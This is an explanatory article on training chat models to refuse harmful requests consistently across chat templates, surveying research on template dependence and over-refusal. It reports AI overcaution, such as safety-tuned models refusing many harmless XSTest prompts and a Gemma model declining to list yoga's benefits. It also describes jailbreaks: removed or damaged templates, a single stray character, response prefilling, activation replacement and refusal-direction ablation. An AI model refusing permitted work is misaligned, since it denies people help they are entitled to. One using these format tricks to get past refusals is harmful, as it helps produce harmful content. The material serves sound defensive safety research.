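# Training refusals under varied chat templates and role formats

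## Chat templates, refusal training and what independence from format means

Template augmentation is a way of training chat models to refuse harmful requests more reliably. A chat model, which is a language model trained further to hold conversations, receives every conversation in a fixed layout of special markers. Nearly all the refusal examples in its training share that layout. When somebody changes the layout or leaves it out, many models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. In template augmentation, developers repeat the training examples under several layouts, some of them broken, and keep the desired response the same. They hope the model will then refuse because of what a request asks for, whatever markers surround it.

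### From a conversation to a token sequence

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user, and assistant (the model). A chat template is the fixed pattern of control tokens and role names that turns this list into a single sequence. Hugging Face, which hosts models and publishes software for running them, describes the chat in its guide *Chat templates* as "still just a sequence of tokens".

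Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, wrote the pattern for a single request as a formula. With $x$ for the request and $\oplus$ for joining sequences end to end, the model's input is

$$f(x) = b \oplus r_1 \oplus x \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

Here $b$ begins a turn and $e$ ends it. The role markers $r_1$ and $r_2$ stand for the user and the assistant. The last marker opens the assistant's turn and has no message after it, because the model writes that message. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

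Model families differ in how they fill in this pattern. The table below shows one harmless request, a question from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, in the templates for Llama 3 and Google's early Gemma models. The last column shows the raw prompt, which is the request with no template.

| Part of the input | Llama 3 | Gemma | Raw prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | the word "user" between two header tokens, then a blank line | a start-of-turn token, the word "user", a line break | nothing |
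| The request | What is France's capital? | What is France's capital? | What is France's capital? |
| After the request | an end-of-turn token | an end-of-turn token, a line break | nothing |
| Opening of the reply | the word "assistant" between two header tokens, then a blank line | a start-of-turn token, the word "model", a line break | nothing |

Line breaks are also part of the template. The choice of markers is largely conventional, and two teams can start from the same base model and choose different ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both derived from Mistral-7B, but the Mistral template wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while the Zephyr template labels each speaker by role. A chat model's canonical template is the one its developers trained it on and intend people to use with it.

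### Training on refusals

To teach a model to refuse, developers collect refusal data: harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe safety alignment in just these terms, as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusal answers. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the written answer more probable, token by token. If $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the refusal and $f_0$ is the canonical template, the training loss for one example is

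$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid f_0(x),\, y_{<t}\big)$$

The loss is a sum over the response tokens only. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training program, leaves prompt tokens out of the loss by default when the data come as prompts and completions. For conversations, it has a setting that counts only the assistant's messages. So training doesn't teach the model to predict the request or the markers around it, but they still affect the loss because every probability in the sum is conditional on them.

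Nearly every example carries the same $f_0$, partly because the Hugging Face trainer automatically applies the model's chat template to every conversation it is given. Google also uses a specific formatter to annotate all instruction-tuning examples for its Gemma models, both in training and in use, according to its *Gemma formatting and system instructions*. This consistency is useful because a model answers best in the format it was trained on. Google tells developers who fine-tune the pretrained Gemma models that they can use any scheme of control tokens as long as it stays the same between training and use. OpenAI (2025) says that gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, will not work correctly outside its own format.

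The loss has no term for any format except the canonical template $f_0$. If two models behave identically under $f_0$, but one refuses harmful raw prompts and the other answers them, their losses are equal, so the training objective does not favour the safer model. Template augmentation adds terms for other formats by including the same $x$ and $y$ under those formats.

### The goal in formal terms

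Let $F$ be a set of formats that includes $f_0$, and let $R_\theta(f(x))$ be the probability that the model refuses request $x$ when it arrives in format $f$. The decision to refuse depends on the request alone if

$$R_\theta(f(x)) = R_\theta(f'(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and all } f, f' \in F$$

A model that refuses everything or nothing also satisfies this equation, so $R_\theta(f(x))$ must also be close to 1 when $x$ is harmful and close to 0 when it is harmless. Developers also want to preserve the quality of ordinary answers. If $U(\theta)$ measures that quality under the canonical template, and $\theta'$ denotes the parameters after the extra training, the condition is $U(\theta') \geq U(\theta) - \varepsilon$ for some small acceptable loss $\varepsilon$.

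The strength of this condition depends on which formats $F$ includes. If $F$ contains only the formats in the training set, a model can meet the condition by learning each one separately and still fail on a new one. A fair test therefore needs held-out formats, meaning templates or layouts that never appeared in training. $F$ should also exclude changes that alter the request itself. For example, a sentence moved from the user's turn to the system's now carries the developer's authority, and for some requests a different answer may be right. Deciding when a change of format also changes the meaning takes judgement, and it is hardest for role markers.

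### Ways a format can change

Someone can replace a model's whole canonical template with another model's. Jiang and colleagues did this with ChatML, a template that OpenAI designed, and with the simpler template of the open model Vicuna. The substituted markers may lose their special status, because control tokens can be specific to one model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Google notes that this is true of Gemma's control tokens. Another model's tokenizer may well split them into ordinary characters.

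Prompts can also lack some or all of the template's tokens. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested models without the tokens that mark the boundaries of sequences and turns, without the role markers, and on the raw prompt. Removing more of the template does not always do more harm. The small Qwen model they started from gave harmful answers to 49% of the requests in one benchmark when only the role markers were removed, and to 32% when it received the raw prompt.

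A role marker may be damaged, with the role name misspelt, or misplaced, so that the user's words appear under the assistant's marker. Rearrangement leaves all the markers intact but changes the order of the parts. The system message might come after the user's message, or, in a model that accepts images, the image might come after the question instead of before it.

Jiang and colleagues studied a related weakness that is easy to confuse with these. A user writes the first few words of a compliant answer just after the opening of the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Every template token is in its proper place, so training on other templates may not help against this attack.

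### Measuring safety and its costs

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The result depends on how answers are judged. Jiang and colleagues used two methods. They searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as harmful, and they also ran the answers through Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify unsafe text. For Vicuna with all control tokens removed, the attack success rate was 90.6% by phrase matching and 40.4% by the classifier. The likely reason is that a model without its template sometimes rambles, and phrase matching counts harmless rambling as harmful. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning can be harmful even if the answer is not. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as safe only if both parts are, and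 takes a majority vote over nine classifications.

The template gap measures dependence on format. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, define it as the safety score with the template minus the safety score without it, where the safety score is in effect 100 minus the attack success rate. A model whose refusals ignore format has a gap of zero. The trouble is that a gap can shrink from either end, as these invented scores show:

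| | Canonical template | Raw prompt | Template gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 95 | 75 | 20 |
| After method A | 95 | 91 | 4 |
| After method B | 78 | 74 | 4 |

Method A did what its designers wanted. Method B made the model less safe in both formats and earned the same gap.

Something close to method B turns up in real results. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusal data in the ordinary way and then with their own method, which hides the template from the model during part of the training. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests in disguise, the ordinary model scored 84.8 with the template and 77.6 without. The new one scored 76.0 and 76.8. The gap of 7.2 points vanished because the canonical score dropped by nearly nine. (On another benchmark, StrongReject, the same method closed most of a 21-point gap by raising the score without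 the template.)

An average template gap can also hide large gaps on individual benchmarks. Before any safety training, the 14-billion-parameter model in the same experiments had gaps of −3.2, −13.1 and +12.4 points on the separate benchmarks. These mostly cancelled out, leaving an average of −1.3, which looks like near-perfect independence from format. None of the underlying scores was much above 75. A template gap means little without both underlying scores for each benchmark.

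Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Testers usually measure it with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as those in the XSTest benchmark. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), over-refusal makes a model less useful and undermines users' trust. Safety training can greatly increase it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a reasoning model refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, while two safety-tuned versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

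Evaluations of template augmentation have to include harmless requests in the altered formats as well as the canonical one. A model could learn from the extra examples to refuse any request in an unfamiliar layout. Its attack success rate on raw prompts would then fall to zero, and its template gap might look excellent, but it would also refuse harmless questions sent without a template, which tests in the canonical format would not detect.

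### Who meets an altered format

Users of hosted chat services seldom control the chat template, because the provider's software adds it to what they type. Jiang and colleagues could run their format changes on GPT-3.5 but not on Gemini or Claude, whose programming interfaces did not allow such changes.

A text-completion interface continues whatever text it receives, and that text contains a template only if the caller writes one. Li and colleagues identify such interfaces as a safety risk in commercial services, along with features that let users set the opening of the model's response. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines have even more freedom, because they control all the software between the request and the model.

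Others change the format by accident. OpenAI tells people who use gpt-oss through a hosted service that they can ignore its format, but anyone who writes their own software to run the model has to reproduce it correctly. Templates also change between versions of one model family. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes control tokens that were new in Gemma 4, and Meta slightly renamed the header and end-of-turn tokens in Llama 4. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps the old formatting code has the wrong template. A less obvious mistake is to format a conversation and then pass it through a tokenizer that adds its own special tokens, so that some appear twice. The number of templates in use gives some idea of the room for error. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face as of April 2026,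 in over 1.8 million files of a single popular format.

Testers can make the same mistake. In one common evaluation program, the tester has to turn the template on with an option, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*. A tester who forgets to do so may report a safety score for a format that few users will encounter.

### Does it matter for open weights?

There is a serious argument that hardening an open model against odd formats does little to protect its refusals, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model, and retraining removes refusals more thoroughly than a missing template does. The training data need not be harmful. Budathoki and colleagues used a machine with four consumer graphics cards to train a small Gemma model to imitate a larger one on ordinary, harmless instructions. The small model's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful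 requests, rose from 16% to 51%. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work showing that owners can also suppress refusals by altering a model's internal activations directly, without changing the template.

Training refusals to hold across chat templates is useful even if retraining can remove them. Retraining takes data, hardware and some skill, while leaving out a template takes none of these, so the training still stops some casual misuse. How much is hard to say, because one person can retrain the model and share it with everyone else. Accidents are a better reason for the training. A developer who loads the wrong template isn't trying to remove the model's refusals and won't retrain it to do so, but the people who use that developer's product still get weaker refusals, and probably nobody involved notices.

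Both points concern people who have the weights or depend on someone who does. Customers of a hosted text-completion service can omit the chat template but cannot retrain the model, so the retraining argument does not apply to them. A determined owner of an open model, however, can retrain it to give harmful answers, even if its refusals originally held in every format. The case for template augmentation therefore has to rest on accidental misuse, casual misuse and hosted services that accept raw text.

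## Why refusals come to depend on the template

Small changes to a chat template can almost triple the number of harmful answers a model gives. Budathoki and colleagues measured this on three small instruction-tuned models, before any distillation: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. They used 320 behaviours from HarmBench, a benchmark of things a safe model should not help with. Another language model worded each behaviour in five ways, and the benchmark's own classifier judged the 1,600 answers. These are the attack success rates in percent:

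| Input | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full canonical template | 12.2 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| No sequence or turn boundaries | 16.4 | 32.4 | 15.7 |
| No role markers | 22.3 | 48.8 | 17.8 |
| Plain instruction layout | 35.4 | 33.9 | 17.8 |
| Raw prompt | 35.7 | 32.1 | 14.5 |

The plain instruction layout has no control tokens. It opens with a sentence of explanation and labels the two parts "Instruction" and "Response".

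All three models score worse with each of the four altered formats than with the canonical template, but the ranking of the formats differs by model. Llama becomes steadily less safe as more of the template is removed. Gemma's scores change much less than those of the other two models, and the raw prompt is the least harmful of its altered formats. Some of Gemma's differences are only two or three points and may be noise, because five wordings of one behaviour are not independent tests.

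Qwen gave harmful answers most often when the prompt had control tokens but no role markers, which suggests that a partly broken template can be worse than none and that the template does not simply switch refusals on. This may be because a raw prompt resembles the ordinary text that fills pretraining data, while control tokens without role names resemble nothing the model has seen, but that is only a guess. Most raw prompts did not get a harmful answer (64% for Llama, 68% for Qwen and 86% for Gemma), so many refusals do not depend on the template, although it matters a great deal for some models.

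### The tokens between request and reply

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the models. At every layer, a language model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In these models, attention updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vectors for the markers before a request contain nothing about it. The markers after the request are the first tokens outside it whose vectors can draw on all of it, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last marker's vector.

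Leong and colleagues call these later markers the template region. In Llama 3, the region has five tokens, from the end-of-turn token to the final blank line. These tokens are the same in every conversation and mean little by themselves, so a model can use their positions to store a judgement about the request. Refusal training under a single template does nothing to discourage this. Leong and colleagues hypothesize that models come to rely too heavily on the information stored there. This reliance is close to the shortcut that Liu and colleagues try to remove with DeShortcut-Align.

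Leong and colleagues tested six chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. For the analysis, they paired harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark with harmless requests that had the same number of tokens.

They began with attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights that determine how much every earlier token contributes to the current one. For a head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $\alpha_R(\ell,h)$ be the total weight that the last token gives to a region $R$, averaged over many requests. The attention shift is

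$$\delta_R(\ell,h) = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}(\ell,h) - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}(\ell,h)$$

A positive value means that the head gives the region more weight when the request is harmful. In all six models, large shifts towards the template region outnumbered large shifts away from it, while the reverse was true for the request's own tokens. For example, one head in Llama 3 8B put its weight on "tea" when the request was about kinds of green tea, but on the word "assistant" in the template when the request was about evading plagiarism checks.

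Attention weights show which tokens a head draws on, but the information it takes from them may not affect the answer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching can test whether a refusal depends on information at particular tokens, such as those of the template. A researcher runs the model on a harmless request and stores its internal vectors, then runs it on a harmful request and records how close it comes to complying. The researcher then repeats the harmful request, but overwrites the vectors at a few chosen tokens with those stored from the harmless run. If the model now comes close to complying, the decision depended on information at those tokens, and if nothing changes, it did not.

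Writing out a full answer for every patch would take far too long, so Leong and colleagues used a compliance probe. They took the final-layer vector at the last token, averaged it over harmless requests and over harmful ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction $d$. The score of an input is $m = x \cdot d$, where $x$ is the final-layer vector at its last token, and a higher score means the model is closer to complying. In cross-validation, the probe sorted requests correctly 98.7% of the time, on average across the models. The effect of a patch is the share of the distance it covers between the two unpatched scores:

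$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}{m_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}$$

The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it makes the harmful request score exactly like the harmless one.

Leong and colleagues patched what the attention heads pass to the last token, either from the template region or from the request, starting with the heads that mattered most and adding more one by one. Patching a few heads in the template region raised the effect substantially. Patching the same heads at the request's tokens did little, and in most of the models the effect stayed smaller than in the template region however many heads they included.

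The request still affects the model, but the last token gets its information about harm mostly from the other template tokens and much less from the words of the request. By the time the last token gathers this information, the other template tokens already carry information about the harmful request. Patching the request's own tokens comes too late to change what the template tokens carry, while patching the template region replaces it. A second patching test, on Llama 3 8B and the smaller Gemma, pointed to roughly where this happens, with the most influential vectors in the middle layers at template tokens before the last.

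Leong and colleagues used their probe to measure compliance, but it might partly track recognition of harm. They built it by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. In models that refuse nearly everything harmful, this contrast coincides with the one between refusing and complying. But *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal along distinct directions. Pushing a model along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request is harmful.

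Another experiment avoids the problem by examining the models' answers. Leong and colleagues had the models respond to harmful HarmBench requests while replacing the information at the template tokens with that from a harmless request, leaving the harmful request itself unchanged. The models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks, and sometimes more often. The difference was largest for the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted some of the jailbreaks well. The intervention needs full access to the model's internals, so it doesn't threaten hosted services, but it shows that information in the template region affects actual refusals.

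The effects of ordinary jailbreaks also appear at the template tokens. In Llama 3 8B, successful attacks weakened the signs of harmfulness at all five of these tokens. In failed attacks, the signs started weak, rose sharply in the middle layers at the last few template tokens, and ended about as strong as for a plain harmful request.

Reliance on the template region is a plausible explanation for the scores in the first table. A raw prompt has no template tokens after the request, so the model has to form its judgement at the request's last token, which it seldom had to do in refusal training. However, Leong and colleagues kept the template in place in all of these tests, so they did not test this directly. Two of their models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, also appear in the table. Both relied on the template region, but removing the template raised Llama's attack success rate by more than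 23 points and Gemma's by only three. Reliance on the template evidently does not determine how much a model loses without it. Gemma may be able to form the same judgement at other tokens.

### More evidence from the assistant's header

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the assistant header, the tokens that open the assistant's turn, in the middle of answers. When a model had already begun a harmful answer, the extra header could make it stop and refuse. The preceding text was the same with or without the header, so the header itself seems to act as a cue for refusal.

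They also trained linear classifiers to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, using the vector at either the inserted header or the last token the model had written. Accuracy with the header was above 99.5% across model families that included Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and it was consistently lower with the last written token. A header token also worked much better than a newline inserted in the same spot, so the advantage does not come from adding just any token. This extends the finding to newer models than those Leong and colleagues tested, although classifying whole conversations is a different task from deciding whether to answer a request.

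In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that largely controls refusal. Removing it from the model's internal vectors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga can be dangerous. They took every candidate direction from the template tokens after the request, so their result shows that those tokens hold enough information to control refusal. It doesn't show that the request's tokens lack that information, because they did not search there.

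### Moving the check into the answer

If the safety check depends on the template tokens, one remedy is to repeat it while the model writes. Leong and colleagues tried this with a probe for harmfulness, $d_{\text{harm}}$, taken from a template token in a middle or later layer. They first confirmed that probes from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B could also recognise harmful content in the first 50 tokens of an answer. Then they applied a rule to each token of the answer as the model wrote it:

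$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + a\, d_{\text{harm}} \quad \text{if } x_i \cdot d_{\text{harm}} > \lambda$$

The vector $x_i$ belongs to the current token, $\lambda$ is a threshold halfway between the average scores of harmful and harmless answers, and $a$ sets the strength of the push. When an answer starts to look harmful, the rule strengthens the internal signal of harm, which tends to trigger a refusal.

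They tested it against three attacks. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt that somebody wrote by hand, PAIR has one language model revise its attacks on another, and AmpleGCG generates strings of text to add to a request. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Attack | Without the added check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
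| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The reductions are large, but they cover only two of the six models. Leong and colleagues had also chosen the probes by their accuracy on answers that PAIR and AmpleGCG had elicited from the models, so AIM was the only attack new to the method, and it had never worked on Llama 3 anyway. The test included no harmless requests, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown. A check that runs during the answer might well help with raw prompts, but this is untested because the test included no altered templates.

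Leong and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It does not change the model's parameters, so the learned reliance on the template remains whenever the extra check is off. They suggest that a lasting fix may have to come from training.

### One stray character

Evidence that refusals depend on exactly how the template ends goes back to a mistake Lin, Brown and colleagues made in another experiment, described in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024). The mistake left one stray character after the template, and the chat model Vicuna began to answer harmful requests. They then tested the same character on eight open models, with 100 harmful requests each. The attack success rate rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna 7B, from 36% to 100% for Guanaco, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM and from 21% to 58% for Mistral.

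Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as vulnerable, but two of the six, Falcon and MPT, are weaker cases. Falcon rose from 73% to 84%, so it refused few requests to begin with, and MPT rose only from 15% to 21%. Llama 2 stayed at zero and Llama 3 reached 3%. Lin and colleagues judged the answers by phrase matching, and a manual check gave the same result in 74 of 80 cases.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the explanation is still useful. A tokenizer merges common sequences of characters into longer tokens, so this character, though very common in writing, seldom appears as a token by itself. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenizers and found that when it does, it is most often followed by a number. With the stray character in place, many of the models began their answers with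 a number, as if starting a list, which none of them had done without it. The first word of an answer often settles whether the model refuses, and an answer that starts as a list is seldom a refusal.

On this account, a habit from pretraining overrides one from refusal training as soon as the input stops matching the format of the refusal examples. The mismatch affects ordinary ability much less than refusals. The same character that changed Mistral's refusals made it only slightly worse at school mathematics problems.

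Lin and colleagues could test the idea on Llama 2, which always began its output with this same character, even without the attack. When they supplied the character themselves, the model continued with a letter and refused as usual. They suspected that some step in Llama 2's fine-tuning had taught it to begin answers this way. To check, they trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 general instructions, but for one copy they added the character to the start of every training answer. Under the attack, that copy gave harmful answers 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the other.

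That experiment was an early, small-scale version of template augmentation, and it shows why tests need held-out formats. The protected copy had learned to keep refusing with one altered ending, but other punctuation marks in the same position still stopped it from refusing.

### Refusals in base models

Not every refusal comes from chat training. A base model has only been pretrained to predict text, in principle without refusal examples or a chat template. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21 of 100 harmful requests and one of 100 harmless ones. The finished chat model refused 98 of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. If a model can refuse before it has seen a chat template, the template cannot be the source of all its refusals.

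Du and colleagues also tested whether the chat model refuses by the same internal mechanism as the base model. They extracted a refusal direction from each, using the method of Arditi and colleagues, and found that the two had little in common. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction from the chat model only cut them to 95%. Chat training therefore seems to have built most of Llama 3.1's refusal mechanism anew, using examples that nearly all shared one template.

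The separation is not complete, though. Du and colleagues also tested a version of the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Adding the base model's direction made this version refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with only 8% for the finished chat model. Some of the base model's refusal mechanism apparently still works after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of chat training, and it may support some of the refusals that survive without a template.

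Base models may also have seen chat formats during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a pretraining dataset made by turning web pages scored as significantly harmful into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. A base model trained on such data would learn to refuse before any chat training, but it would learn this from dialogues with two labelled speakers, which is also a format. Refusals in a base model are therefore good evidence that refusing doesn't depend on one particular chat template, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on format at all.

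The base model's 21% is also well below the results for chat models without a template. In Budathoki and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 gave no harmful answer to 64% of raw prompts. The comparison is rough, since the models and benchmarks differ and an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that some of what a model learns from refusal examples carries over to other formats. If so, template augmentation would have to strengthen refusal behavior that is already partly present in those formats.

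How hard that is may depend on what fails when the template is missing. If the model still recognises a raw prompt as harmful but links that recognition only weakly to refusal, a modest number of examples in other formats might be enough to strengthen the link. If the recognition itself happens mainly at the template tokens, the model would have to learn to do it elsewhere, which seems harder. *HARC* (2026) gives some reason to think that the link can be trained. It, too, finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and its fine-tuning method ties them together at positions in both the prompt and the response, improving safety with no reported loss of general ability.

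## How training sets with varied formats are built

A developer trying template augmentation might have 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, with four formats for training and two more for testing. The developer still has to make several small decisions about responses, tokens and proportions, and some of them change what the model learns.

Several companies have published recipes for training data that vary the wording of exam questions, the syntax of tool calls, or the layout of conversations that a classifier reads. None of these recipes changes the chat template around refusal data. As far as published reports show, that has happened only in research experiments, such as one that retrained Vicuna on altered templates.

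### Requests and responses

The developer first chooses one response to use for each request in every format, either a refusal if the request is harmful or a helpful answer if it is harmless. The harmless requests must appear in the same formats as the harmful ones, or the model could learn to refuse anything in an odd format. It makes sense to write all the responses before formatting anything, because a model that answered separately in each format would give worse answers in the formats it handles badly, and the developer would then train it on those answers.

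*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) has similar rules for rewriting exam questions. The rewriter keeps every number, unit and condition, changes the wording, shuffles the answer options and updates the correct letter to match. Refusals rarely need such updates, but some helpful answers do, such as one that mentions "the picture above" when the new layout puts the picture below.

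### Choosing the formats

A model can come to rely on anything that stays the same in all its training examples, such as the chat template or a folder name. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a model trained on 2.3 million records of a coding agent at work, all with the code in a folder called /workspace. The model still looked for that folder in tests where the code was elsewhere. Tasks that did not state the folder took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. The developers varied the folder in later training.

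For the worked example, the developer might choose these formats:

| Format | How the request appears | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical template | control tokens and role names intact | training |
| Plain labels | "User:" and "Assistant:" as ordinary text | training |
| Damaged markers | control tokens intact, role names missing | training |
| Raw prompt | the request alone | training |
| Foreign template | another model's markers, as ordinary text | testing only |
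| Rearranged template | control tokens intact, system message after the user's message | testing only |

The rearranged template needs a system message, so the developer adds a short one to every example except the raw prompts and varies the wording so that these examples don't all share the same message.

The two test formats come from families that are absent from the training data. Holding out only a variant of a training format would be a weaker test. For instance, training on missing role names is similar to training on misspelt ones, so good results on misspelt names would be poor evidence about new formats in general.

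*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually perform better and vary less across wordings when they train on more templates (ways of phrasing a task) per task, though one small Llama model did better with two templates than with three. Picking the best templates in advance was unreliable, because a choice that helped one model did not reliably help another. Random selection gave the most stable results. If chat templates behave the same way, a developer should focus more on adding formats than on choosing which ones to add.

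*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model that uses tools, with varied tool chat templates. A tool chat template sets how the prompt lists the tools, how the model writes a call and how the result comes back. The developers used plain descriptions, JSON, XML-style tags and layouts modelled on Python and TypeScript. With the amount of data and the training settings fixed, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose with the number of templates.

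The same developers tested how well models write tool calls in the formats of five coding programs. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored between 83% and 98% on each. GLM-4.7, another open model, scored 100% on one and 0% on another. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with fixed data, since the models differ in many other ways. The training data for Qwen3-Coder-Next also came from many such programs, so it may have included some of the five formats.

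Other developers prefer a single format, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes as normal practice. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, reports using the same conversation format in all five stages of training after pretraining for its open models. *ACLArena* (2026) converts all its tool-use data to one template, arguing that a model that must learn several ways to write the same operation gets a fragmented training signal and transfers less between tasks.

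That argument is weaker for refusals, because the model only has to read the varied formats and writes the same response every time, whereas a model that uses tools has to write calls in each format. The results for Qwen3-Coder-Next are also evidence against the argument, since that model had to write the different formats and still improved.

### Rendering each request

Rendering means producing the exact text the model will read. The simplest plan is to render every request in every training format. In the example, this gives 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 training examples. Each format has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, so the format carries no information about whether to refuse.

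The alternative is to draw a format at random for each example. The safety classifier in *Shieldstral* (2026) learned from data made this way. It has 3 billion parameters and is built on a Mistral model. It reads some content together with a question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and answers yes or no. When the content is a request with its reply, the developers' software picks one of seven format families:

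- basic labels such as "Prompt" and "Response"
- role names in square brackets
- XML-style tags
- bold Markdown labels
- the role names "Human" and "AI"
- phrases such as "User says" and "Bot replies"
- no labels at all

Shieldstral's developers wanted to keep the classifier from overfitting to one style of delimiter. Their experiments compare training stages, fine-tuning methods and ways of merging models, but they do not compare training on one format with training on seven, so the benefit of the variety is unknown. All seven format families also sit inside the user's message, while the classifier's own chat template stays fixed. Because Shieldstral judges other systems' conversations and never has to refuse a request itself, its scores do not measure how format variety affects a chat model's refusals.

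Random draws suit Shieldstral, which has about 54 million training samples, but they are riskier in a small set. If the developer in the example made four passes over the 2,000 requests and drew a format at random each time, the model would again train on 8,000 examples. But a given request would never appear in the canonical template with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%, and only about 9% of requests would appear in all four formats. With so few requests, rendering each one in every format takes little extra work and removes this randomness.

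The developer should also check automatically that each rendered prompt contains the whole request exactly once and has no accidental characters at the end, since a single stray character after the template was enough to undo Vicuna's refusals.

### Control tokens or ordinary text

A tokenizer can encode the same chat template marker in two ways. If it recognises the marker as a control token, it converts the whole marker into one vocabulary entry with its own vector, which appears almost only in chat training. Otherwise, it splits the marker into several ordinary tokens, such as brackets and the word "user", whose vectors mostly reflect their use in other text. The model therefore receives different sequences from prompts that look identical on a screen, and what it has learned about one may not carry over to the other.

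*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compares two ways of showing a model the history of a conversation with tools, either as separate messages in the model's own template or as text inside one user message. The content was the same, but tool calling was about 6–8% better with separate messages in all three Qwen models tested. The change in tokens may not explain the whole difference, because the single message also puts the assistant's earlier words under the user's role.

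A sensible rule for template augmentation is to tokenize each format as it would be tokenized in actual use. The canonical, damaged and rearranged formats contain real control tokens, because a developer who damages or rearranges the template still uses the model's own tokenizer. The foreign template is encoded as ordinary text, because the model's tokenizer usually treats another model's markers that way. Adding those markers to the vocabulary would create tokens that the model would never encounter outside the training set.

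The developer has to inspect the token IDs to confirm all this, since the difference isn't visible in printed text. Some requests also contain the characters of a control token. The tokenizer should treat those characters as ordinary text, or the request could open or close a turn.

### Masking the loss

With training formats $F_{\text{train}}$ and a weight $w_f$ for each format, the training loss becomes

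$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \; \sum_{f \in F_{\text{train}}} w_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid f(x),\, y_{<t}\big)$$

The loss is still computed only on the response tokens. This matters more when some prompts contain deliberately damaged markers, because including prompt tokens in the loss would also train the model to write those markers.

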